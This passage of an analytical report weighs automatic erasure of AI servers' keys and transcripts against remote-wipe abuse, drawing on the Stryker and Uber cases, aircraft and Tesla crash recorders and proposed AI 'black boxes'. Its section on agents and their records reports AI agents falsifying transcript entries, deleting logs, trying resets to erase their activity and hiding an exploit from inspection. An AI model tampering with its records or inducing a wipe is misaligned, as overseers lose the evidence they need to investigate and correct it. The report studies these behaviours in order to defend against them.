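Under the rule, staff must pause a test unless they can rule out a real problem. The on-call staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Had the rule applied, they would have had to pause it, because the problem was real and nobody could have ruled it out. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a judgment in hindsight, but a day would have been ample time for a 30-minute decision.

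Thirty minutes may be too long to stop a theft. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the pause could come an hour after detection. By then, an intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could have copied 450 GB of a 1 TB model. Someone who has opened a sealed server's case may need only moments to read a key, which is why tamper-responding hardware acts automatically.

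### A data center, a hospital and a battlefield

If the theft of a leading model from a data center would cost the developer $300 million, in line with what such models cost to train, and p is 1 percent, the expected loss is $3 million, so a wipe that costs $200,000 is clearly worthwhile. But p could be far lower, because guards keep most attackers out and technicians routinely open equipment to replace failed accelerators. Erasure would stop being worthwhile if p fell below about 0.07 percent. A false wipe could also interrupt a training run and leave thousands of other chips idle. If that raised R from $200,000 to $5 million, it would be better to lock the server and send someone to look at it, even with p at 1 percent.

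Erasure is harder to justify for a hospital device that reads scans. Suppose the model and the patient data on it are worth $5 million to protect, so the expected loss is $50,000 at the same p. One day without the device could easily cost more than that in delayed diagnoses, some of which would cause harm that money doesn't measure well. The device's records may also be the only evidence of what doctors saw from it about a patient who was later harmed. The better response is to lock the device, keep its data encrypted and have doctors read the scans themselves until someone has checked it.

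For a military system, the answer depends on who is holding it. Once an enemy has captured a vehicle with a model on board, the owner has lost the service and the records whether or not the system erases itself, so R and V are close to zero. The alarm is also very likely to be real. If p is 50 percent, erasure is worthwhile for an L of $400,000 even with the full $200,000 cost. Before capture, a false wipe could disable the system during an operation and get people killed. Ordinary field conditions would make a false wipe more likely with commercial hardware. IBM's 4769, for example, isn't meant to run below 5 °C. A sensible design would require much stronger evidence of tampering while the system is still in contact with its owner.

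### If the model is extremely dangerous

Someone who fears catastrophic misuse could object that these sums are too small. Suppose a stolen model has a 1 percent chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. L is then $10 billion, and with p at 1 percent the expected loss is $100 million, 500 times the cost of a wipe. Erasing would be worthwhile even if only one alarm in 50,000 were real.

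That is a strong argument against ignoring the alarm, but it doesn't show that erasing is better than locking the server. For that comparison, L should include only the losses that erasure would prevent and a lock would not. If a lock would fail in one attack out of 1,000, erasure prevents an additional $10 million in losses per attack on average. Multiplied by p, that is $100,000, which is less than the $200,000 erasure costs. With these numbers, erasure is better only if the lock would fail in more than one attack out of 500. Disconnecting the server might fail less often than that against an intruder on the network, but it would do little against someone with a probe inside the case, so the argument for immediately erasing the keys still holds for that kind of attack.

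The value of the evidence also rises with the danger. If the alarm concerns the model's own behaviour, other copies may have the same fault. Records that raise the chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point are worth $100 million, as much as the expected benefit of the wipe. L and V are both guesses at this scale, and a tenfold error in either would determine whether erasure is worthwhile.

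With such a model, accidental wipes would cost the developer less than real attacks. Ten wipes a year at $200,000 each would cost $2 million. If one real attack per decade put $10 billion at stake, the expected loss without erasure would be $1 billion a year. If erasure failed in one attack out of ten, the expected loss would still be $100 million a year. A developer who believed these numbers would have good reason not to put the model on 10,000 servers in other people's buildings.

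## Can an attacker, or the AI itself, cause a wipe on purpose?

The accidental wipes in the previous section struck random servers at random times, but someone who causes a wipe on purpose (an induced wipe) can choose the server and the moment. The target might be a hospital's scan-reading device on a busy morning, or a server whose transcripts an auditor has just requested. Setting off the sensors is easy because engineers design them to catch even people who are trying hard not to set them off.

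### Someone with access to the machine

Anyone who can touch a sealed server can set off its physical triggers. On a device like the IBM 4758, cutting into the case, chilling it or letting the battery fail would each cause a wipe.

A vandal who only wants to stop the service gains little from triggering a wipe, because smashing the server would also stop it. A wipe is much more useful to someone who wants to destroy evidence, because a technician can often recover files from a smashed server's drives, but nobody can read encrypted files once the only key is gone. A deliberate wipe also looks like an accident if it follows a cold night or a flat battery. In the fleet example, 99 percent of wipes were false alarms, so investigators would usually be right to assume that a new wipe was one too.

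The timing of a wipe can still be evidence that someone caused it on purpose. At a false-trigger rate of 0.1 percent a year, a server has about a 1 in 52,000 chance of wiping itself by accident in any given week. Suppose that one customer in 1,000 would wipe a server to avoid an audit. If a server then wipes itself in the week before its audit, the wipe is about 52 times as likely to be deliberate as accidental. The ratio would be lower if someone had moved or serviced the server for the audit, because that makes accidental wipes more likely.

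### A stolen administrator account

A remote command can wipe thousands of servers, while a person at the machine can wipe only one at a time. Many companies install management software on staff laptops and phones so they can erase any that are lost or stolen. On 11 March 2026, attackers used this function against Stryker, a US company that makes surgical equipment and implants.

The attackers took over an administrator account at Stryker, created a second one with full authority and sent the wipe command through Microsoft Intune, the service Stryker used to manage its devices. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) cites a source of the news site BleepingComputer who said the attackers erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. Handala, a group with links to Iranian intelligence, claimed more than 200,000, but the lower figure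 is more credible because the attackers wanted publicity.

On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026) also cited a source who named Intune, and relayed Irish news reports that Stryker had sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland. One unnamed employee said that people with Outlook on their personal phones had those phones wiped too.

The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) acknowledge that hospitals rescheduled some operations with personalised implants because of shipping delays. According to MassDevice (2026), the company told investors on 9 April, 29 days after the attack, that it was fully operational again. Stryker's quarterly *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that higher manufacturing and supply chain costs, mainly from idle production time, cut its gross margin by two percentage points. On sales of $6.02 billion, that comes to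 about $120 million, although other factors offset most of the fall in the margin. The figure covers the whole attack, so the wipes alone may have cost less.

Stryker at first said it had found no malware. On 23 March, it reported that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. So investigators found important evidence despite the mass wipe, but Stryker doesn't say how much evidence was lost.

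In a smaller campaign, wiping victims' phones helped the attackers continue. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Konni, a hacking group with links to North Korea, posed as counsellors and human rights activists and distributed malware disguised as stress-relief programs. The hackers stole victims' Google passwords and used Find Hub, Google's lost-phone service, to reset the phones remotely. TechRadar's *North Korean hackers hijack Google's Find Hub* describes the resets as a way to cover the hackers' tracks. The resets also stopped calls and messages from reaching the victims, so acquaintances who noticed something wrong couldn't warn them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Genians Security Center*. Meanwhile, the victims' infected computers were spreading the malware to their contacts.

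Sealed AI servers would be an attractive target for the same kind of abuse. The Stryker attackers erased about 440 devices a minute. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 servers would take less than 25 minutes to erase. A developer who expects ten accidents a year won't keep 10,000 spares, so the servers would have to be restored without them. At the previous section's $120,000 per unprepared server, that would cost $1.2 billion.

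An attacker might be able to trigger a wipe on some servers remotely, without a password. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's draft specification, a server wipes its key if it fails to renew its authorization in time, so someone who cut the connection to the key service for long enough could make many servers wipe their keys at once. The main damage would be lost working time, because the service could release the keys to the weights again later. However, transcripts would be permanently lost if their only key was on the server and the server wiped that key too.

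An intruder who controls the wipe command could erase a few servers as proof and demand money to spare the rest. Wiping everything would leave the attacker with nothing to sell back, which is why ransomware gangs encrypt their victims' files and keep the key.

### Companies with something to hide

A company that wants to keep evidence from investigators already has the accounts needed to send a wipe command, whereas Stryker's attackers had to break in first.

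In the mid-2010s, the ride-hailing company Uber used a remote "kill switch" when authorities raided its offices. The switch cut office computers off from the company's internal systems, so investigators found blank screens or locked machines. A Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal found that Uber had discussed or used the switch more than a dozen times in at least six countries over two years. During a raid in Paris in November 2014, it took effect 13 minutes after the request. Uber said it shut down the machines mainly to keep investigators from seeing more than they were entitled to. No prosecutor charged the company with obstruction of justice.

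The switch locked computers but deleted nothing, according to a spokeswoman for Uber's former chief executive. When tax authorities raided Uber in Montreal in May 2015, they got no information, but they returned with a second warrant and Uber cooperated, according to *Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US* (2018), an Associated Press report. If Uber had erased the data, the second warrant would have been useless unless there was another copy.

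Uber's decisions also involved several people. Local managers usually made the request, a regional manager and senior executives discussed it, and headquarters in San Francisco typically gave the order. A former company lawyer in Europe said colleagues objected but headquarters ignored them. Requiring several approvals does little to protect evidence if all the approvers work for the company that the evidence could harm.

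On the sealed server from the first section, the customer and the developer have different interests, and each could cause a wipe without the other's consent. If the customer's staff had told the agent to approve false invoices, they could destroy the evidence by opening the case, then blame the movers. If a fault in the model had caused the harm, the developer could do the same by letting the server's authorization lapse. Uber's executives asked for the kill switch in emails that reporters later obtained, but a person can trip a sensor without sending a written request.

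### AI agents and their own records

No agent in the 2026 incidents is known to have been able to trigger a tamper response. The closest evidence is what the agents did to their own records, and most of it comes from the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They think this is an underestimate because their AI classifier applied the criterion narrowly. Looser searches, which also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer, gave about 50 percent. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, contain false entries, in which the recorded result of an action is not the real one. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that returned a word identifying it as a test instead of its normal output.

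The agents' stated motive was to pass the cybersecurity test. They could already get the correct answers by cheating, but they believed that the automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for it. OpenAI had not set up such a check. In every case of transcript tampering that the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was about the scorer, not about people. Wijk and colleagues also searched more broadly for attempts to deceive humans and found few. The most severe included a malicious code change with a misleading description.

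This evidence of motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, which is not always accurate. But the agents did not alter their reasoning, even where it described the plan to cheat, and a scorer or a person with the full transcript could have read it. An agent trying to hide its plans from people would have had good reason to alter it first.

Some agents tried to erase recent activity from their transcripts by causing container resets. The investigators saw no attempt succeed by 13 July, the last day they were allowed to examine. A successful reset could have erased its own evidence, so the transcripts alone couldn't show whether one had happened. The investigators relied partly on the agents' message board, which documented a long series of failures.

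Other agents edited or deleted logs inside their own environments. They had correctly worked out that these logs were not the actual transcripts, but some tried anyway in case it helped. The transcripts were stored elsewhere, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had altered them.

More skilful tampering could have escaped notice. The classifier missed some of the false entries, including those by the agent that had started the message board, and a perfect falsification would leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that if such tampering had occurred, they would expect to see some cases between crude tests and perfect concealment, and they saw none. That argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but it applies less well to the days after 13 July, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

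METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 describes an agent that erased its traces. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, recounts that Anthropic gave a model a very hard cryptographic puzzle. The model tried to trick the program that checked its answer, and designed its exploit to erase itself afterwards in case anyone inspected the files. A tool for interpreting the model's activations labelled the deletion a "cleanup to avoid detection". Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* instead says the aim was to avoid file integrity checks. These are usually automatic, so it's unclear whether the model was hiding from a person or another program. METR's report covers 44 incidents, and METR does not conclude from them that the agents have coherent long-term goals.

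An agent doesn't need such goals to cause a wipe. A model trained to get a passing score might have a reason to erase a server if that would remove the record of a failed or dishonest attempt. If an alarm responds to misbehaviour, the model can set it off by misbehaving. An outsider can also set it off by getting the model to misbehave, for example with an email containing hidden instructions like the one in the EchoLeak case. The outsider wouldn't need an account on the server or access to the building.

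An agent might trigger a wipe even if the wipe would end its own run. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Other agents looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to take part.

### Who should be able to order a wipe

The Hugging Face investigation directly supports keeping the trigger and the important records where the monitored system can't reach them. The agents could edit their local logs but, as far as anyone found, not the real transcripts. The IBM 4758's separate erase circuit applies the same principle to physical attacks. An alarm about behaviour, however, has to examine what the model does, so the model will always have some influence over it. Limiting that alarm to a pause is safer, because a model or an outsider who sets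 it off can then interrupt the service but not destroy anything.

For remote commands, the usual defence is to require approval from more than one person. A week after the attack on Stryker, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organizations to require a second administrator's approval to wipe devices. Wiblin reports that in May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar rule for reading weights, requiring two users to approve access, and Google DeepMind planned to introduce one.

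An approval rule that counts accounts instead of people is easy to defeat. Stryker's attackers reportedly created their own administrator account, and OpenAI's agents created 22 during the July incident. CISA therefore recommends requiring a second approval for changes to administrators' permissions as well as for wipes. The Uber case suggests that the approvers should also come from organizations with different interests. On the sealed server, the customer and the developer could each hold half of the authority to erase transcripts. This would make evidence harder to hide, but either of them could block a justified erasure, and decisions would take longer.

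A cap on the number of remote wipes would limit the damage even if an attacker obtained every approval. If the developer allowed five a day across the fleet, erasing all 10,000 servers would take 2,000 days. The cap would rarely block a legitimate wipe, since the fleet has only about ten wipes in a normal year. It would have to exclude wipes triggered by the sensors inside the cases, because otherwise thieves could set off five wipes and then steal a sixth server with its data intact.

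A reversible first stage protects against both accidental and malicious wipes. The server locks immediately, but erasure happens only after a waiting period during which someone can cancel it. If the wipe commands at Stryker had only locked the devices for the first 24 hours, the company might have been able to unlock them that same day. An attacker can still use the lock to stop the service, and a key still exists during the waiting period, so someone could steal it.

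Copying records to another machine as the agent works makes a wipe much less useful to anyone who wants to hide something. An agent or intruder would then have to alter several records and keep them consistent. Wiblin similarly argues that an AI agent trying to survive an investigation would need transcripts, command histories, cloud records and credentials to all agree. The copies also give a thief a second place to take confidential data from, so they need their own encryption and other protections. A later section covers such designs.

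### Do these checks help a real thief?

Someone worried about theft could object that every approval and waiting period gives the thief more time. Uber's switch took 13 minutes in Paris, with people standing by to operate it. In that time, an intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy about 98 GB, a tenth of the weights on the sealed server.

The objection is weak when the intruder is on the network, because the defender can unplug the network cable immediately, without a second signature, and decide about erasure later. Disconnection can also be abused, but the damage ends when someone plugs the cable back in.

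The objection is much stronger when the thief has opened the case. Waiting for even one person's approval would take too long, so the sensors have to trigger the wipe automatically. The owner then has to accept that anyone who can touch the server can also wipe it, but can still limit what the wipe destroys.

| Trigger | Who could abuse it | Suitable check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor inside the case | Anyone who can touch the server | No delay, but erase only keys to data with a copy elsewhere | The copies need protection too |
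| Remote command | An intruder or insider with an administrator account | Lock first; two independent approvers and a daily cap for erasure | Slower erasure in a real emergency |
| Lapsed authorization | Anyone who can block the connection | Stop the model, then wait before erasing | A stolen server keeps its key for longer |
| Alarm about behaviour | The model, or someone who manipulates it | Pause until people have looked | Idle machines |

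The waiting period after a lapsed authorization is the hardest to set. If it is one hour, a two-hour network failure wipes every server it affects. If it is three days, a thief who steals a server has three days to work on it before the key is erased, with only the sensors in the case protecting the key during that time. A developer who trusts the case can choose a long wait, while one who expects attackers from a foreign government may prefer a short wait, even though it makes induced wipes more frequent.

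The abuses at Stryker and Uber and in the Konni campaign all used remote commands, where extra checks reduce security the least. We can't tell from these cases how often people trip tamper sensors on purpose, because a successful attempt would probably be mistaken for a flat battery.

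## What do flight and vehicle recorders teach?

Unlike a tamper-responding module, an aircraft's flight recorders keep their data through an event that destroys almost everything around them. Airliners have carried voice recorders since the 1960s, but investigators have still lost recordings they needed, usually through routine overwriting or power loss.

### What the recorders keep

An airliner has two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls. A modern US airliner has to record at least 88 of them, and the memory holds the last 25 hours. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' headsets and from a microphone, usually in the panel above the pilots. It records speech, radio calls, alarms, switches and engine noise. Investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed or when a system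 failed.

Both recorders work in a loop, so new data replaces the oldest when the memory is full. The first voice recorders kept 30 minutes of audio and later ones kept two hours, which remained the US minimum until recently.

The memory sits inside an armoured capsule, and only that capsule has to survive. The US specification for voice recorders relies on an industry standard called ED-112A, whose tests include:

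- a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds, roughly what it takes to stop dead from 500 km/h;
- a 227 kg weight that falls three metres and drives a steel pin into the capsule;
- a fire at 1,100 °C for an hour and, separately, 260 °C for ten hours;
- the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 metres.

### Who may erase a recording, and who may use it

The voice recorder has an erase function because it is a permanent microphone in the pilots' workplace. On a Boeing 737, a pilot erases the recording by holding down a button for two seconds. The button works only when the aircraft is on the ground with the parking brake set, a condition engineers call an interlock. US certification rules also require a design in which neither an accidental press nor the impact of a crash is likely to trigger the erasure.

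Under the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, a recorder's erase function must prevent normal replay and copying, but accident investigators may still be able to recover deliberately erased sound with specialised techniques. On an AI server, the equivalent would be closer to locking the data than to destroying its key.

Other protections limit who can get a recording and how they can use it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates accidents, may not release cockpit audio to the public, although it can publish the relevant parts of a transcript. In a lawsuit, a party can normally get the audio only if a judge decides that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, may not use a recording to fine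 pilots or take away their licences.

Pilots' unions don't think these protections are enough. When the FAA proposed longer recordings, 37 of the 114 comments it received raised privacy concerns. Atlas Air's pilots told the agency that the change would "drastically increase the likelihood" of misuse (Claims Journal, 2024). Other commenters expected crews to speak less freely, which could cause accidents. The FAA decided that the value to investigators outweighed these concerns, but its rules don't cover what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back.

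### Overwritten and cut off

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, but nobody pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker, so its two-hour loop had overwritten the whole flight by the time anyone tried to save the audio. "There was nothing on the cockpit voice recorder," said Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The flight data recorder has a longer memory and still had data from the flight, but it doesn't record what pilots say to each other.

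An earlier case was potentially much worse. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. The recorder overwrote the audio of the approach before airline officials learned how serious the incident was, so investigators had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) counts 14 investigations between 2003 and 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten the audio, and at least 14 more by January 2024.

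A fatal crash normally cuts the power and stops the recording loop, which preserves the last two hours. After a near miss, the aircraft keeps running and the recorder keeps overwriting its oldest data. Investigators are therefore most likely to lose recordings of the events they could have learned from without anyone dying.

The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders in October 2018, and Congress ordered them in May 2024. The FAA's rule followed in February 2026.

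| Aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | 25-hour recorder required |
|---|---|
| New airliners, and new transport aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats | If built from 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more | If built from 2 February 2027 |
| Other new, lighter aircraft | If built from 2 February 2029 |
| Airliners already in service | By 16 May 2030 |

Europe has required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built since January 2021. The Alaska Airlines jet was about two months old, so a European airline would have needed one on it. Cost hardly explains the American delay, since the FAA puts the extra cost of a 25-hour unit in a new aircraft at $5,209 or less. Replacing the recorders in the current fleet would cost more, about $580 million for 23,000 aircraft, or $25,000 each.

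A longer loop gives people more time to act, but somebody still has to stop the recorder within about a day. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-25-04* (2025) on the Alaska flight therefore called for effective airline procedures as well as 25-hour recorders.

Both recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before the plane crashed, according to ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record*. They did not record those minutes, when the crew was dealing with the emergency. The Boeing 737 landed at Muan, South Korea, on 29 December 2024 without its landing gear down, hit a concrete structure and caught fire. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died.

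The Korea Times (2025) relayed reports that the aircraft had no backup battery for its voice recorder. A working one would have supplied more than nine minutes of power, enough to record the missing audio but not the missing flight data. In The Nightly's *Jeju Air black box data missing from last 4 minutes before crash*, a former government investigator also pointed to a power failure, but suggested that the aircraft had lost all power, possibly including a backup.

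The United States has required about ten minutes of backup power for recorders on new airliners since 2010, but the Jeju Air jet was built in 2009. The FAA's 2026 rule covers recording time and doesn't add batteries to older aircraft. An airline can therefore meet the new requirement with a recorder that stops recording when the aircraft loses power.

The IBM 4758 also has a battery for when the main power fails, but uses it to guarantee erasure. A sealed AI server might need two batteries, one to destroy the key to the weights and another to finish writing the log.

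### The crash data from a Tesla

Modern cars can record far more than speed and braking, and the manufacturer may hold the best copy of the data. The Florida lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen to that data when the manufacturer holding it is also the defendant.

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

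The car's computer immediately compiled a data snapshot of what its cameras and software had detected and sent it to Tesla, whose system confirmed that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes testimony that this was standard practice for Teslas.

When the victims' side asked for the data in 2023, Tesla said it had never received the complete snapshot. It had searched its index for two identifiers, found neither, and concluded that the car hadn't sent the snapshot. But *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) states that the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along.

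Police had custody of the car's computers. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took them to a Tesla service center, where a technician copied some files and told him the files were corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that switching it on could start automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

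The police still had both computers when the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. This time, the experts worked from a forensic copy (an exact duplicate of the memory), so they didn't need to start the original. Within minutes, a hacker known online as greentheonly found the snapshot and the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

He could do this because marking a file for deletion leaves its contents in place until something overwrites them. If the car had used cryptographic erasure, the only readable copy would have been the one Tesla said it didn't have.

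What happened to the copy on Tesla's servers remains disputed. Thadani and Siddiqui report that an Autopilot team manager testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete it. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was neither deleted nor corrupted. Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent and ordered it to pay the cost of recovering and testing the data, but she wasn't persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it.

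At trial, both sides used the snapshot. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs said the car had failed to warn the driver. Tesla's lawyer said the same video proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The recording established what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was to blame.

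In August 2025, the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee, and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argues that accusations of a cover-up unfairly influenced the jury. The judge had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that it showed a guilty conscience. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla's appeal.

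### From aircraft and cars to AI systems

The easiest practice to copy is to start recording before anyone knows there will be an incident, as all these recorders did. Deciding how long to keep the data is harder. An airline usually knows about a crash at once, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover Claude's attack of January 2026. That is roughly 5,000 hours, or 200 times as long as the new cockpit loop.

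Storage isn't the reason to keep AI logs for less time than that. A sealed server that handles 5,000 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, writes

5,000 × 4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 630 GB

of text in a year of continuous work. That is less than its 1 TB of weights. The stronger argument for deleting transcripts early is the one the pilots make, that people's words could be misused. Aviation's answer has mostly been to restrict who may use a recording and for what purpose. A company could likewise keep a year of encrypted transcripts and allow access only for investigating an incident.

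An aircraft recorder needs armour because it travels with the thing that may crash. A server can send its records elsewhere while it runs, as the Tesla did. If the customer's data must stay in the building, the server can write to a second machine in another room. The Tesla case suggests keeping the first copy for some time after the second arrives, since an automatic confirmation doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the file four years later.

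Interlocks are useful, but on a sealed server they should cover routine deletion as well as deliberate erasure. Nobody pressed an erase button in the Alaska Airlines, Air Canada or Tesla cases. The two aircraft recorders overwrote their loops, and the car marked a file for deletion after an upload. A server could suspend the automatic deletion of transcripts after any serious alarm until a person has reviewed the alarm. It could also block erasure of the key to the transcripts until another machine confirms that it holds a copy. This works against a thief at the machine only if the copy already exists, because otherwise the server would delay the wipe.

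The analogy is weaker for the weights, because anyone who steals them has a working copy of the model. Someone who steals a flight recorder gets private conversations and some measurements, but nothing that helps them build or fly an aircraft. Transcripts and logs are much more like cockpit recordings. They are sensitive mainly because of what people said and did, although the transcript of a cyberattack may also contain working attack code or passwords.

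Investigators who have a model's weights can also rerun the model many times in the same situation and change one detail, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The NTSB can listen to cockpit recordings, but it can't repeat a flight with the same pilots and one instrument changed. Applying aviation's rules only to the logs would leave out the evidence from these reruns, and protecting the weights only as well as an airline protects a recorder would make them easy to steal.

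People sometimes have a motive to edit a flight recorder's data, which is one reason its erase button has an interlock, but the aircraft itself plays no part in tampering. Some of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, put false entries in their own transcripts. A recorder for AI agents therefore has to withstand both the incident and deliberate attempts by the agents to falsify its records.

### Proposals for an AI black box

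In 2017, before today's language models existed, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a recorder for all relevant data, including the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, the part that makes its ethical decisions. An investigator could trace that state through the moments before an accident to discover why the robot chose wrongly.

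That was plausible for a robot whose ethical rules were in a separate program with readable states. A language model has no such program, and recording its activations wouldn't by itself explain a decision. *The Flight Recorder for AI Agents*, an undated proposal, nevertheless recommends recording agents' neural activations. Recomputing them from saved text and weights would usually take far fewer resources than recording them.

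Later work on robots was more practical. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafted an open standard for recording a robot's sensor readings, movements and control decisions. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident investigation with volunteers. One wore an exoskeleton and acted out an accident. Others played the investigators, interviewed the wearer and witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the recorded data. An AI company could rehearse an investigation, as airlines rehearse emergencies, to find out which records are missing before a real incident.

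Two systems from autumn 2026 are designed for AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) focuses on detecting changes to the record. For each action, its prototype stores what the model proposed, which safeguards checked it, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed as a result. It also stores where the information and any delegated task came from.

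Each entry contains a hash of the previous one. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so they would have to rewrite every later entry too. To make even this rewriting detectable, the system regularly combines the latest hashes into a single 32-byte value and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger the operator can't rewrite. Anyone with a disclosed entry and a short proof can then check that the entry was part of the original record.

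In tests, this method detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. Recording took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. For 100,000 actions, that adds up to about five seconds and 51 MB, and publishing the hashes in batches of 100 cost $2.30. These figures come mainly from synthetic workloads, but they suggest that recording time, storage and expense are no obstacle.

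A bigger problem is that Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's written reasoning from the recorder. They exclude it because it varies between providers and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because contracts may forbid customers to log it. In the Hugging Face case, a record without the reasoning could have shown what the agents did, but the evidence that they wanted to trick an automatic scorer came largely from their reasoning. An operator that runs its own model has less cause to exclude the reasoning.

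The hashes also prove only that nobody changed an entry after the recorder stored it. An intruder who controls the machine can write new false entries, and the system doesn't guarantee that every action reaches the recorder, so an intact chain can still be false or incomplete. A separate record can reveal the gaps, as the message board did at OpenAI.

Tamper-triggered erasure could also make encrypted entries unreadable. The prototype can encrypt each entry with its own key, so that an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest private. It derives these keys from one master secret. If a wipe destroyed the only copy of that secret, nobody could read the entries, although the hashes would still show that they had existed.

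*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that packages each run as a folder of files with a signature and a timestamp. The recorder can replay a run by supplying the recorded tool results, and it stops with an error if the new run differs from the original. Because the agent is a possible attacker, the recorder treats the folder's contents as untrusted once a run has started, and it removes and records certain kinds of file that the agent could have planted to mislead it.

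NovaFabric's default response to a fault is less suited to a dangerous agent. If NovaFabric fails, it logs the error and lets the agent continue. That makes sense for an office assistant, since few companies would accept a recorder that stops their work. But in a test of how well a model attacks software, an agent that could break the recorder could then continue unobserved. In such a test, the agent should stop when the recording stops. Unlike an aircraft in mid-air, an AI run can usually do this.

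### Who holds the recorder

None of these designs would have resolved the dispute in the Tesla case. The company could leave the plaintiffs without the snapshot just by failing to find it, without falsifying anything. The second copy survived because the police kept the car's computers for five years, which nobody had planned as a safeguard.

In aviation, an independent body normally takes custody of the flight recorders after an accident. The airline has to preserve them until the NTSB collects them. The NTSB reads them in its own laboratory, and the FAA, the regulator, gets the data through the NTSB. This separation is useful because an investigation may find that the regulator was partly at fault. If the NTSB doesn't take part, the FAA can take the recorder itself, and returns it to the owner afterward. After the Jeju Air crash, South Korean officials sent the recorders to the NTSB in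 the United States for closer examination.

Custody begins only once someone knows there is something to investigate, so custody didn't help in the Alaska Airlines case. But once investigators have custody, they don't have to ask the company they are investigating to select the evidence, as METR's staff had to at OpenAI.

One drawback of the NTSB's independence is that it can recommend changes but can't order them. More than seven years passed between its recommendation on voice recorders and the FAA's rule. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stronger arrangement for AI, in which a government agency would have some access to the internal workings of the system it was investigating and could require all relevant AI providers to improve their safety and security. The proposal covers only the most extreme threats to national security.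 It would make reforms faster, but companies might be less open with an investigator who can also give them orders.

An investigator of AI incidents would need stronger security than an aviation laboratory if it took custody of model weights. It might hold models from several companies, which would make it a more attractive target than any one company. For logs and transcripts, an outside body could keep its own copy, closely following aviation's example. For the weights, it could instead have the power to prevent deletion and order tests, while the encrypted files stay where they are.

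## What does the law require to be kept or deleted?

Since August 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has allowed the European Commission to order some AI companies to keep data it needs to check whether they are following the law. Most of the Act's standing rules on logs don't apply yet, and other laws and contracts give companies reasons to delete the same records.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

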